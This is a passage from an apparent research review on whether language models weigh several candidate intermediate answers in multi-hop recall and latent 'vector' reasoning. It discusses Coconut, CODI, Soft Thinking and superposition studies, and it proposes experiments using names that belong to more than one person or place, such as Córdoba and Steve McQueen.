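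An even split averaged over many prompts does not show that both candidates are present in one run, because a model that confidently picked one chain each time, and was right half the time, would give the same average. To see the mechanism, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer model from scratch on prompts with five chains, using letters in place of people. Over about the first 400 training steps, the model learned to spread its probability evenly over the ends of all five chains. Shortly after step 800, it suddenly learned to give the right one.

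During the guessing stage, the model mixes candidates within a single run. In the last layer, the final token attends equally to every item that appears second in a fact and averages their contributions. The middle item of each chain appears twice, as the second item of the first fact and the first item of the second. Its two contributions have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves the ends of the chains with roughly equal scores.

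This guess is a distribution over final answers, but it isn't distributional reasoning, because the model does not follow each intermediate answer to its own conclusion and the guess does not depend on which person the question names. Instead, the model cancels out the intermediate answers. Once it improves, it uses the queried person to find the right intermediate answer, and uses that to find the final answer, as the single-retrieval account describes. Guo and colleagues report that large language models also learned to handle the irrelevant chains after a few steps of further training.

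Training here rewards one definite answer, and the prompt contains everything needed to find it, so dropping the alternatives should help a model. Keeping them would be less of a disadvantage when the model has to recall a fact it is uncertain about.

### Models trained to reason in vectors

Some researchers design models that could hold several candidates at once. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the last hidden state back into the model as its next input, so the model takes several steps before it writes anything. Because the hidden state is a vector, it can combine several options instead of naming just one, as a written word must.

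*Reasoning by Superposition*, by Zhu and colleagues, proves that such vectors let a model keep all plausible search paths in parallel. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) builds on this proof and explains how a model could learn to do this from examples that each show only one path. During training, the internal score for matching the next step stays bounded, so the model ends up giving comparable weights to several plausible steps.

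These results concern what training can produce. Whether models really do it is the question that Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, put to three kinds of model. Their main test was ProsQA, a set of puzzles such as: every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug, every wug is a blicket, and Rex is a dax, so is Rex a blicket or a gorple? Both "wug" and "zug" are possible next steps, and only "wug" leads to the answer. For some of the models, accuracy with and without the vector steps was:

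| Model | With vector steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| 2 layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models, which had first learned to predict ordinary text, barely needed the vectors. The final answer dominated their hidden states from the start, so they seem to have found it in one pass and then kept it. The models trained from scratch, on a simplified version of the puzzles, did need the vectors, as removing them showed. Their intermediate steps gave most weight to the right next item and a significant share to wrong neighbors such as "zug". No one changed that share alone, so its effect on the answer is unknown.

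Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds an ordinary model a blend of the words it might have written next. In QwQ 32B, replacing the blend with its most probable word hardly changed the hidden states (average cosine similarity 0.996). But the blends were already close to a single word. Their average entropy was 0.18, about that of a 96 to 4 split, so the replacement changed the input very little.

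A better test gave Pythia 1B equal blends of randomly chosen words. The lens predictions stayed spread out until the last layers and then narrowed sharply. This pattern did not appear in a model with random weights and grew gradually over training, so it seems to come from learning to predict the next word. Late narrowing allows the middle layers to process several candidates. By contrast, in the experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, blends of two countries resolved into one a little over a third of the way through the layers.

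Other results also point to one dominant path. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites an analysis by Wu and colleagues in which the most probable word largely determined what followed in Soft Thinking, and experiments in which Coconut and CODI, a related method, did not improve when given several valid solutions to each problem. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's trained reasoning pattern collapsed when the model ran, so the researchers could not at first check whether Coconut explored several paths.

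A model can also favor one answer while its hidden state still contains another. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, used yes-or-no questions for which repeated runs of Coconut and CODI models gave both answers. At each vector step, they recorded the probability of the less likely answer:

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

When they scored the two answers in a fixed answer template, this value was low from the first step. When they read the hidden state in a separate prompt, it was much higher and fell only at the last step. The losing answer remained readable for most of the run but had little influence on what the model would have answered at that point. The same could be true of a rival country that appears in the logit lens.

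*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) traced how CODI uses one correct intermediate value. The model multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 3, 4 and 5, it gets 13 and then 66, which leaves 16. In these two-hop problems, the intermediate value (13 in the example) was readable at all six vector steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. Swapping in another problem's hidden state changed the answer mainly when the swap was made just before the vector steps or at the first two. At later steps, the swap soon stopped having an effect, although the value was still readable.

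With four or more hops, the model kept only the last one or two intermediate values in readable form. Each problem has exactly one correct value at every step, so these experiments provide little evidence about uncertainty. As in the city questions, though, the model uses an intermediate answer at one position and leaves a readable but unused trace at another.

### Names with more than one owner

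A distribution over intermediate answers would be most useful when the question allows more than one. "Steve McQueen" is the name of an American actor and a British film director, so the country where Steve McQueen was born could be the United States or the United Kingdom, and its capital Washington or London. Both countries fit the question, and neither is active just because it resembles the other.

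Cities work the same way. There is a Córdoba in Spain and another in Argentina, so the two possible capitals are Madrid and Buenos Aires. Merin dropped city names that occur in two countries, which was sensible when each question needed one correct answer, but a rival test should keep them. A researcher could weaken Argentina at the city's token, hold Spain fixed and see whether Buenos Aires becomes less likely. Adding a few words of context, such as a mention of the mosque in the Spanish city, would gradually shift the balance between the two countries and show whether the answer changes smoothly or jumps.

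If the model settles early on the Córdoba in Spain, its middle layers may contain no representation of Argentina to remove. That would favor single retrieval, at least for names the model knows well. The invented people that Shalev and colleagues used would test names the model doesn't know.

Some questions have many correct intermediate answers. *BioHopR* (2025) is a set of such questions in medicine, including one that asks for a disease treated by a drug with a given side effect. Suppose three drugs have the side effect. The one the model recalls most strongly treats migraine, and the other two treat high blood pressure. A model that retrieves one drug should answer "migraine", while a model that weighs all three may answer "high blood pressure". As with the three possible fathers, weakening the model's recall of one of the blood pressure drugs would show whether that drug had contributed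 to the answer.

### Inserted rivals and natural rivals

In direct tests, the leading intermediate answer affected the final answer in many two-hop questions. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) also reports that changing the unstated intermediate answer in layers 17 to 21 affected the final answer, while a control change had almost no effect. In the Gemma and DeepSeek experiments, an intermediate answer taken from another run made its corresponding final answer more likely, though often not the most likely.

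But researchers inserted those rivals, and a model may respond to an inserted country without using the countries it weakly activates by itself. To show that natural rivals contribute, someone has to remove one and see the answer it leads to become less likely. The best available hint is *ADAG*'s map of the Dallas question, where features for other states were active but hardly affected the output. That is only one question, and because its answer is well known, other states should matter least there.

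None of these experiments holds the leading candidate fixed and removes a weaker one that the model produced on its own. Most of the tools for such an experiment exist. Merin's method isolates the directions for 25 countries at a position where the model uses them, and it includes controls for copied inputs and random changes. A researcher could reduce one weaker country within the country component, instead of replacing the whole component, and record the odds of that country's capital.
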